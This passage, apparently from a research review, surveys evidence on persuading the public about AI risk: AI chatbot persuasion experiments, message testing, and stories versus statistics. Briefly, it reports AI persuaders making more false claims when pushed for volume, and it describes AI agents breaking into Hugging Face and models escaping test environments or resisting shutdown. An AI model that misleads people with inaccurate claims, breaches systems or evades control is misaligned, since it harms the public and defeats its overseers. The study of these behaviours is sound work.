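Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar finding for centuries-old theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. A 20% fall would take a person who rated her belief at 80 down to 64, so she would still believe the theory. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made this point to Science News in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, adding that whatever need had drawn people to the theories probably remained.

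The 2024 paper's finding still looks sound after corrections to its data. The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern after Costello and colleagues reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two of their own experiments.

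Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked what makes such conversations persuade people. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and facts and evidence.

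Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Every other strategy, including storytelling, was less persuasive than facts. Moral appeals and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences, did worse than no strategy. Telling the model about the listener's politics and background added less than half a point on average. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

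The extra claims were often wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. The errors do not seem to have helped persuade people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent facts. It is more likely that accuracy fell because a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of true ones.

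### Against expert humans

Those experiments compared AI models with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

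| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been chance. AI also did better than professional fundraisers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a fundraiser. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

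The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell roughly half as much.

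Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and artificial, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. But this is a pattern among group averages, and nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Something besides the number of claims also seems to matter. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but persuaded no better. Perhaps the debaters chose their points more carefully.

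Combining these results with Petty and Cacioppo's theory also raises a problem. If facts persuade because people think them through, the quality of arguments should matter more than their number. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants who heard more falsehoods hardly suspected it. Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments among their peripheral cues, because a person who isn't thinking hard may assume that a case with many points in its favour must be right. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that each claim might persuade a little, or that a longer list is more likely to include a point that a particular listener finds convincing. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

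Belief changes that rest on cues should fade faster than changes that rest on argument, so durability might have helped to settle the question. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. That left 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans', so the AI's persuasion did not obviously fade faster, but both estimates are too imprecise to say more. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

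### What a leaflet can do

Few campaigners can offer everyone a 15-minute conversation. They have articles, leaflets and speeches, which cannot respond to each person's particular doubts. An advocate who cites the AI experiments in favour of a fact-filled leaflet is therefore assuming that the facts persuaded people, rather than the replies to their doubts.

The 2025 experiments provide a partial check, because some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for one model, a difference of 2.9 points, and 52% more persuasive for another, a difference of 3.6 points. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the effect of conversation, though participants were paid to read it. At that rate, a campaign would change opinion about as much in total by getting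 three people to read its message as by talking to two.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations that contained different numbers of claims. They did not test a static message with five claims against one with thirty, so their results don't show that a leaflet should contain as many facts as possible. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments typically wrote nearly 2,000 words per conversation, in instalments, to someone who was replying. The same text in a leaflet would be longer than Rand Paul's article, and most people would stop reading.

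In *This House Debates AI* (2026), an AI model argued against human experts in formal debates, and raters who took no part judged the result. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. The raters found it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing and no better on evidence. One possible reason is that an AI loses much of its advantage when it cannot respond to the person it is trying to persuade. This is only a suggestion, because the model, the opponents and the judging method also differed from those in the conversation experiments.

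The subject matter is a larger obstacle. Most of the conversations were about current political issues, and the researchers measured agreement with a policy, not belief about how likely a disaster is. Conspiracy theories do involve beliefs, but mostly about past events that left records. The greenhouse studies come closest to a slow risk, but their few hundred participants mostly accepted the conclusion already. None of these experiments tried to change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. If an AI gave the warning, listeners who knew it was an AI might interpret it as an admission or as publicity.

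Advocates may also have fewer facts to offer about AI risk. The researchers counted claims that a fact-checker could look up, but the most important claim in a case for existential risk from AI is a prediction, which nobody can look up. Advocates can support that prediction with safety test results, surveys of researchers and reports of accidents, but most of the evidence that a doubter could check for herself concerns what existing systems have already done.

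## The case for present harms and real incidents

Supporters of a third view would start with what existing AI systems have already done. They think that a message's subject, and whether it describes something that has happened, matter more than whether it is a story or an argument. A parent who has read about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can see why a government might want rules for chatbots without reading a novel or a table of statistics.

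People who hold this view disagree about whether to mention catastrophe. Some would leave it out, because they expect that voters who demand regulation out of concern for jobs or children will get laws that also make a catastrophe less likely, whatever those voters believe about extinction. Others want the public to believe that a catastrophe is possible, and think a real incident is the best way to convince people. Evidence that one strategy works is not evidence for the other, because the first is meant to win support for policy and the second to change a belief.

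### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues would leave extinction out of messages to the general public. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death and remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives (the self-reference effect). Hardly anyone can connect an AI takeover to their own experience.

People who make this case cite internet searches as a sign of what reaches the public. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the statement on extinction signed by leading AI scientists both made headlines in 2023, yet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. The timing suggests that the news prompted the searches, but a search shows curiosity, not a change in belief, and some people may only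 have been following the family's lawsuit.

Their surveys give less support to the idea that people worry more about harms that affect their own lives. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But Trippenbach and colleagues note that in various polls, around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. If jobs and children make better subjects for a campaign, it must be because people feel those worries more strongly or are more willing to act on them.

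In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which makes people choose between messages instead of rating them one at a time. This is an advantage because people tend to give everything high marks on rating scales. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly picked messages, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. A typical respondent saw every message about three times. Each message's score was calculated from these choices.

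Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and the three messages about children performed most alike. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

This ranking doesn't divide harms by whether they have already happened. An AI-assisted attack with weapons of mass destruction was still hypothetical, but it ranked above mental health, where the harm had already made the news. Concern about jobs was also largely about the future, since US unemployment stood at 4.2% when Trippenbach and colleagues were writing. The more successful themes all involve things people already feared before AI came along. The test is therefore better evidence that the subject matters than that a harm must be real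 before people will listen.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than the wording, but one message lowered the mental health theme's score: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have scored zero, about the middle of the ranking. Existential risk may also have scored low partly because of the three messages chosen to represent it.

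### Whether people know what persuades them

MaxDiff scores show how 18 messages compare with one another, not whether any of them changed minds. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure opinions before and after reading. They recorded which messages people found compelling, and people are poor judges of what changes their minds.

In 2017, pollsters asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (*Asking About Attitude Change*, 2021) think most of these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. In their experiments, people reported much less change in their opinion if they could state it first. Similarly, people who took the MaxDiff test could have chosen the message about jobs because they already agreed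 with it, in which case it would have done little to change their views.

Researchers have also checked ratings against measured effects, with mixed results. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude on its subject. But this correlation compares people, so it doesn't show whether the messages they rate higher work better, which is what a campaigner needs to know. People who hate smoking tend to rate every anti-smoking advertisement higher than contented smokers do, so ratings can correlate with attitudes even if they put the advertisements in the wrong order.

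In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared 151 pairs of messages. The message that people rated higher was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, a rate he could not distinguish from chance. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a series of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, had a similar result. The researchers tested four highly rated messages. All four made people more willing to follow health guidance than no message did, but none was consistently better than a standard public health message.

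AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes an experiment in which campaign practitioners and ordinary people tried to predict which of 172 political messages would be more persuasive. Both groups did barely better than chance. Predicting what will persuade others is a different task from saying what one finds compelling oneself, but the result is a reason not to rely on anyone's judgment of which messages will persuade, even an experienced campaigner's.

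One study provides better evidence for MaxDiff. *New Study Gives Progressives an Advantage on Policy Messaging* (2022), by the Democratic campaign group Priorities USA, reports testing messages for President Biden's Build Back Better bill with both MaxDiff and a randomised trial. The two rankings correlated at 0.9. However, the trial covered only half as many messages as the MaxDiff survey, which suggests about five, and two random orderings of five messages would correlate that strongly about 4% of the time. All the messages also argued for the same bill. MaxDiff may be good at finding the best argument for one proposal but worse at comparing messages about jobs with messages about extinction, where respondents can vote for the issue they care about more. Priorities USA adds that even its lowest-ranked messages probably increased support, so ranking last does not mean that warnings about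 existential risk fail.

### From worry about jobs to petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings about jobs move people to act, as measured by their willingness to sign petitions. The study involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read nothing, and the others read one of three statements by an invented politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions because of automation and AI, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and the balanced one combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

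Among people who read nothing, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement about the economy raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who had read the pessimistic statement were also 12 percentage points more likely to give job losses as a reason.

It was less clear what action readers wanted. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, but support for a robot tax was significantly higher among readers of the warning than among readers of the optimistic statement.

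The results for petitions were different. Battiston and colleagues offered everyone a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change that share, but the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The fall came mostly from people with no settled opinion on the subject, who may have become less sure that any of the petitions was right. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed, and just over half of them chose the balanced petition.

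The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one, which left mobilisation about where it was. That is still a disappointing result for Trippenbach and colleagues. Their respondents picked jobs as the theme most likely to get them to do things such as sign a petition, but reading an actual warning about jobs did not make more of them willing to sign. One possible reason, based on their focus groups, is that participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of the threat as political, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. The speaker may matter too, since some people who would listen to a colleague distrust anything a politician promises.

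The rise in demand for intervention may also have been brief. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected a lasting rise of 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one of two or three points.

Other researchers have tried showing people what AI can do. In 2025, Anelli and colleagues made videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of each of several occupations, and showed workers the video for their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, this affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Unlike a story or an argument, a demonstration lets people judge what a model can do without trusting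 anyone's forecast. An accountant who watches a model do her reconciliations, for example, can judge the quality of the work better than most journalists could.

People who learn what AI can do still have to work out what it means for them. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs About Bots*, told German tax advisors how far AI could automate work in their firms, which the advisors had been underestimating. The advisors raised their estimates of the risk, especially for routine jobs, and expected higher productivity and better finances, but did not change their short-run hiring plans. Proof that AI can do a clerk's job could therefore frighten the clerk and please the employer who pays her.

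Demonstrations are less useful for catastrophic risk because researchers can only demonstrate what current models do. Showing a model deceive a tester or find a security flaw lets people see one step in the argument for that risk, but viewers could conclude from a clumsy attempt that there is little to fear.

### A real incident in place of a warning

Some campaigners want to make catastrophe itself believable, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one attempt. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious combined this with discussion in separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It ran one round in late July 2026 and another in August.

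The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Many participants saw the talk of future dangers as fearmongering. Between the rounds, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of that incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that catastrophe now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

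An incident is probably more persuasive than a warning from an executive. The Quinnipiac poll found that most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and a listener can suspect that a chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is advertising it. The credibility of a breach doesn't depend on anyone's motives in the same way. A breach is also evidence against the objection that AI systems act against their makers' wishes only in films. The August participants compared films, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to something that had actually happened.

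The evidence for the size of the effect is weak, though. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no participant numbers. The August script also differed from the July one in ways other than the incident. It openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the poorly received claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which was received much better. Any of these changes, or the news in the weeks between, could have made the script more persuasive. Participants also hear one another react, so a few horrified people can influence the rest.

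Even if the incident changed people's beliefs, it is unclear why. People may need a real event, or they may only have needed to hear from someone other than Musk, Altman and Amodei, in which case warnings from independent scientists would have worked equally well. A randomised experiment could separate these explanations by showing one group the incident, a second the same warning from scientists, and a third the same warning from the executives. Researchers would also need to question participants again later, a lesson from the research on whether extreme weather changes beliefs about the climate.

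National polls offer a rough check on how much an incident changes public opinion by itself. About the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in Pew's February poll as in the Associated Press and NORC poll of late September, two months after OpenAI acknowledged the breach. The two polls used slightly different questions, and neither asked about catastrophe, so opinion on that may have shifted unnoticed. But the simplest explanation is that most people, like most of the August participants, had never heard about the breach. For an incident to change people's minds, they have to learn about it, and someone has to explain to them why it matters.

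Participants in the July groups supported the six policies Engagious described, which included government testing of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to particular measures. If support is similarly independent of worry about catastrophe in larger samples, campaigners for a testing law may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. They might still need to if the law became expensive, or if opponents argued that it would not bind China, a point some of the conservative men raised.

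### Whether one danger crowds out another

People who campaign on present harms often also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets this out as a formal argument and questions each step. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and concern about existential risk followed. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from current harms.

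In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the claim holds for individuals. They recruited 10,800 people for three experiments in 2024, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

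The handful of catastrophe headlines changed what people believed, even though their theme came last in the MaxDiff test. People who saw them rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so people who gave higher ratings may only have concluded that a catastrophe is possible.

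Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis would predict that new fear about extinction pushes out older fears about bias and jobs. These experiments show little sign of that, at least straight after reading.

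Critics of extinction talk can fairly reply that their complaint is about distraction in institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

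Attention to present harms may also crowd out attention to existential risk. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners on how to get people to see bias in AI as a matter of social justice. In its focus groups, examples from policing, health insurance and child welfare shifted the conversation away from AI as an existential threat. One example was the AI that police use to predict where crime will happen. It learns from arrest records, and police make more arrests where they patrol more, so it sends still more police to Black neighbourhoods that are already heavily patrolled.

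A definition of AI had a similar effect on participants who had argued that it thinks for itself and might one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI finds patterns in data and is not conscious. The FrameWorks Institute regards this as progress, because people who see AI as a tool under human control are more ready to ask who controls it. But the arguments for existential risk don't depend on AI being conscious, so the definition doesn't answer them. A system could break into a computer network or resist being switched off without any awareness.

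These discussions involved only 36 people, in six groups in August 2023. The FrameWorks Institute also ran survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, which give firmer evidence on a narrower question, the effect of messages about bias. A message that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with a control group, while a message about echoing social bias in general raised it by 1.75%. The surveys did not measure fear of catastrophe, so the evidence that examples of bias reduce such fear comes only from the small groups.

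Still, Engagious got a different result. Both organisations told people about things AI had already done, but one audience became more willing to believe in a catastrophe and the other stopped talking about one. The most likely reason is that the audiences drew different lessons from the examples about what AI is. A model that breaks out of its test environment is a small instance of losing control, whereas a policing tool that repeats the bias in its data is an instance of people building and using a tool badly. If a campaigner opens with the policing tool and then turns to loss of control, she may have just taught her audience that AI only does what people have put into it.

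## Do stories or statistics win when compared directly?

Once a campaigner has picked an AI harm, she has to choose between describing one person it happened to and reporting how many people it affects. Researchers have compared these two kinds of message for decades, and the meta-analyses of their experiments seem to contradict one another. Some find that stories clearly affect opinion, while others find that statistics persuade better. Much of the disagreement arises because different experiments compared stories with different things.

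### Better than nothing, or better than facts

Researchers can test whether a story persuades anyone by comparing it with an irrelevant message or no message. To test whether storytelling adds anything, they need to compare the story with the same information without the plot and characters. A story can persuade more people than no message does but no more than the information alone, because facts also persuade more people than no message does.

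*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that people who had read, heard or watched a story were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted it than people who had not (r = .17, from 37 comparisons and 7,376 people). The effects on attitudes (.19), intentions (.17) and behaviour (.23) were similar, though only five comparisons measured behaviour. On an evenly split question, an r of .17 would raise agreement from 50% to about 63%. This is fair evidence that stories change minds, but it does not show whether a novel would change more minds than a report.

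Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, using randomised experiments with film, television and radio. The figures below are in standard deviations, like d, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one (63 comparisons) | Story against a non-story message with equivalent content (14 comparisons) |
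|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| All outcomes | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

The first column shows a reliable effect on all four outcomes, but every interval in the second includes zero. The two overall figures are nearly equal, which, taken literally, would mean that a story beats the facts by as much as it beats no message, so the facts had no effect. Experiments on factual messages, such as the one with Rand Paul's article on the flat tax, make that hard to believe. The 0.23 is more likely a poor estimate. For beliefs, which matter most to someone who wants the public to think a catastrophe is possible, the best guess is that stories work about as well as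 facts, but an advantage or disadvantage of a third of a standard deviation would also fit the data.

AI lags furthest behind other issues in salience, the priority people give to an issue, and there is even less evidence on this outcome. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether a story raised salience. The average effect was 0.16, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46. None of the studies compared a story with facts on this outcome.

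The experiments may also understate the effect of stories, because participants could not choose what to watch or switch it off. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may lie in attracting an audience. In one study they cite, participants found a drama about detecting cervical cancer more interesting and enjoyable than a didactic film on the same subject. If a film and a lecture move each viewer equally and ten times as many people watch the film, the film has ten times the total effect. This is a good argument for commissioning films about AI, but these experiments do not test it. Stories had smaller effects in the field (0.11) than in the laboratory (0.32), so laboratory results may overstate what stories can achieve in practice.

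### What the direct comparisons found

*Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Allen and Preiss, 1997) combined 15 investigations and found that statistical evidence was more persuasive than narrative evidence. The difference (r = .101) was enough to turn an even split into 58% to 42%.

*Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found the opposite. It pooled 34 comparisons from 25 studies with 9,330 participants, and stories were more persuasive by r = .063, a small advantage that would turn an even split into 55% to 45%. It included only experiments that compared stories with non-story messages, so its result does conflict with Allen and Preiss's. Shen, Sheer and Li suggest that newer studies, better-made videos and their restriction to health may explain the difference. Another team pooled 65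 direct comparisons from 50 studies, on health and other subjects, and found practically no difference (r = .016, interval −.014 to .045).

Shen and colleagues found no clear difference between print stories and those on audio or video, although their result is often summarised as showing that stories work on video but not in print. The average advantage was .086 for audio and video, which was statistically significant, and .048 for print, which narrowly missed significance, but the difference between the two could easily have arisen by chance (p = .334). Length may matter more, since print stories of 400 words or more had an average advantage of .071, compared with .007 for shorter ones. The longest print story was 1,212 words and the longest recording lasted 11 minutes, so we can't infer much from these results about books or feature films.

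The studies behind the average also differed widely in their results. Two experiments from 2013 each tested videos about cervical screening on roughly 800 women. The story did clearly better than the factual version in one (r = .197) and no better in the other (r = −.015). About 60% of the variation among the 34 results is beyond what chance would produce, and the purpose of the message accounts for some of it. Stories had a small advantage when they encouraged prevention or screening, but none when they urged people to stop smoking or drinking.

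Stories and statistics may be good at different things. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The proposed reason is that beliefs and attitudes, like statistics, depend mainly on thinking, while intentions depend more on feeling. If so, statistics would work better for convincing people that AI is dangerous, and a story would work better for getting them to write to their representative.

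Shen and colleagues' results do not fit this division. Stories had a slightly larger advantage over non-story messages on attitudes (.060) than on intentions (.044). Some of the non-story messages were arguments without statistics, which may be less persuasive than good statistics. Shen and colleagues did not analyse beliefs, so their overall result does not show that stories are better at changing them.

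Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, attribute the mixed results to how emotionally engaged the audience is. In their meta-analysis of 61 papers, anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the threat was severe, the subject was health or the issue affected the person herself, and less persuasive when the threat was mild, the subject wasn't health or the issue affected other people. AI catastrophe is an extremely severe threat, which favors stories. But it isn't a health issue, and Americans see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves, so the other two conditions favor statistics. By these criteria, a story should have a clearer advantage when it is about a chatbot harming the listener's own child.

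Environmental messages resemble AI warnings more than most health messages do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised both perceived risk and the intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and had more effect when they described the local area. The health research, by contrast, favours statistics on perceived risk. The two sets of studies may be measuring different things, though, because questions about perceived risk often ask how worried people are as well as how likely they think the harm is. A story could increase worry without changing the estimate.

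So stories may be better than facts at making people worried and willing to act, at least on environmental subjects. None of these meta-analyses shows that stories are better at convincing people that something is true.

### Experiments too small for the question

The results conflict partly because the differences and the experiments are both small. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) examined the statistical power of the individual studies behind 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect.

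Most of the 34 comparisons that Shen and colleagues list were too small to show whether stories or statistics persuade more. Half had 141 participants or fewer. If the true advantage of stories is r = .063, a study with 141 participants has about a 12% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would take nearly 2,000 participants, and the largest comparison had 1,533. The result of any one of these small experiments therefore mostly reflects chance, and a campaigner can't cite it as proof that stories win or that they don't.

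Together, 34 weak studies contain a good deal of information, but selective publication could easily shift their average by more than .06. Rahmani and colleagues checked their own collection for one symptom of selective publication, larger effects in smaller studies, and did not find it. That is reassuring about the research on film and television, though the check can miss other kinds of selective publication.

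In the British experiments with AI persuaders, which had plenty of participants, facts persuaded people more than storytelling did. This is strong evidence about chatbots discussing politics but weaker evidence about stories in general, because an anecdote in the middle of an argument gives people little time to become absorbed.

### Messages that combine the two

Campaigners can use both stories and statistics, for example by opening with one person's story and following with the numbers, as many newspaper features do. Choi and colleagues recommend combining the two in environmental campaigns. But even if stories are better for one outcome and statistics for another, a mixture may not have both advantages, because the numbers could interrupt the story or the story could distract from the numbers.

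In *Verbal persuasion in marketing*, Orazi, Hamby and colleagues (2025) used a meta-analysis to examine what leads customers to process a message as an argument or as a story, and whether it matters if the message is written or spoken. They then asked marketing professionals what they expected, and some of those expectations did not match the evidence. The effect of messages that blend argument and story was still unclear, so they ran a separate experiment on it. Advice about blended messages for shoppers would apply only loosely to AI risk, because a shopper can usually try the product and find out whether the message was true.

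An older result suggests that combining stories with statistics could backfire. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors tend to favour one identified victim over many statistical ones. Participants then gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell. If analytical thinking weakens sympathy in this way, adding a table to a moving story might reduce its overall effect. However, the tendency that participants were taught about is now in doubt.

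To test whether combining stories and statistics works for AI risk, researchers could give some people a story, others the statistics, others both and the rest neither. The combined message would have to be no longer than either of the others, because Shen and colleagues' print results suggest that length alone can make a story more persuasive.

### One victim or many

Ward and colleagues compared stories and statistics about AI risks in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They used ChatGPT to draft short texts about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited the texts to be similar in length and tone. For each danger, one version described a single victim and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia,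 rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one text.

Concern rose after every text, though some of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. This problem affects the comparison between versions less because both groups read something alarming. Participants who read about a single victim were more concerned than those who read statistics, but the difference was small (b = −.06, p = .016; the minus sign means lower concern in the statistical group). With this many participants, that p-value implies an r of at most about .06, almost exactly the advantage Shen and colleagues found for health stories.

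Ward and colleagues think the single-victim texts worked better because they were more vivid. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came through how vivid participants found the text. Vividness accounted for −.04 of the total effect of −.06, and the remaining −.02 could easily have been chance. How controllable the risk seemed made no difference.

The single-victim versions are described as more vivid than the statistical ones in the main text, but as less vivid in a graph caption. The caption is probably wrong, because if the statistical versions had been more vivid, the mediation result would make sense only if vividness reduced concern, which would be strange. Still, a swapped label in the data could reverse the conclusion, so someone should check the files, which Ward and colleagues have made public.

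Even with the labels right, a mediation analysis doesn't prove that vividness caused the concern. The researchers chose which text each person read, but they didn't control how vivid each reader found it. If the text alarmed someone for another reason, perhaps because the victim resembled her sister, she might also have called it vivid. A better test would vary the vividness, for example by giving one group a detailed story about a single victim and another group the same story told flatly.

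The harms in these texts were also concrete. The most compelling text was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. This suggests that a story about a harm can work even if the harm hasn't happened. But people already know what a poison does to a body, and a gradual loss of control has no comparable victim. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the finding extends to existential risk from AI, and said that overly specific takeover scenarios seemed to backfire.

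### The trouble with the identifiable victim effect

Ward and colleagues present their result as an extension of the identifiable victim effect, people's supposed tendency to help one specific person more readily than many anonymous ones. This effect was for years among the best-known findings about charity, but it has not held up well.

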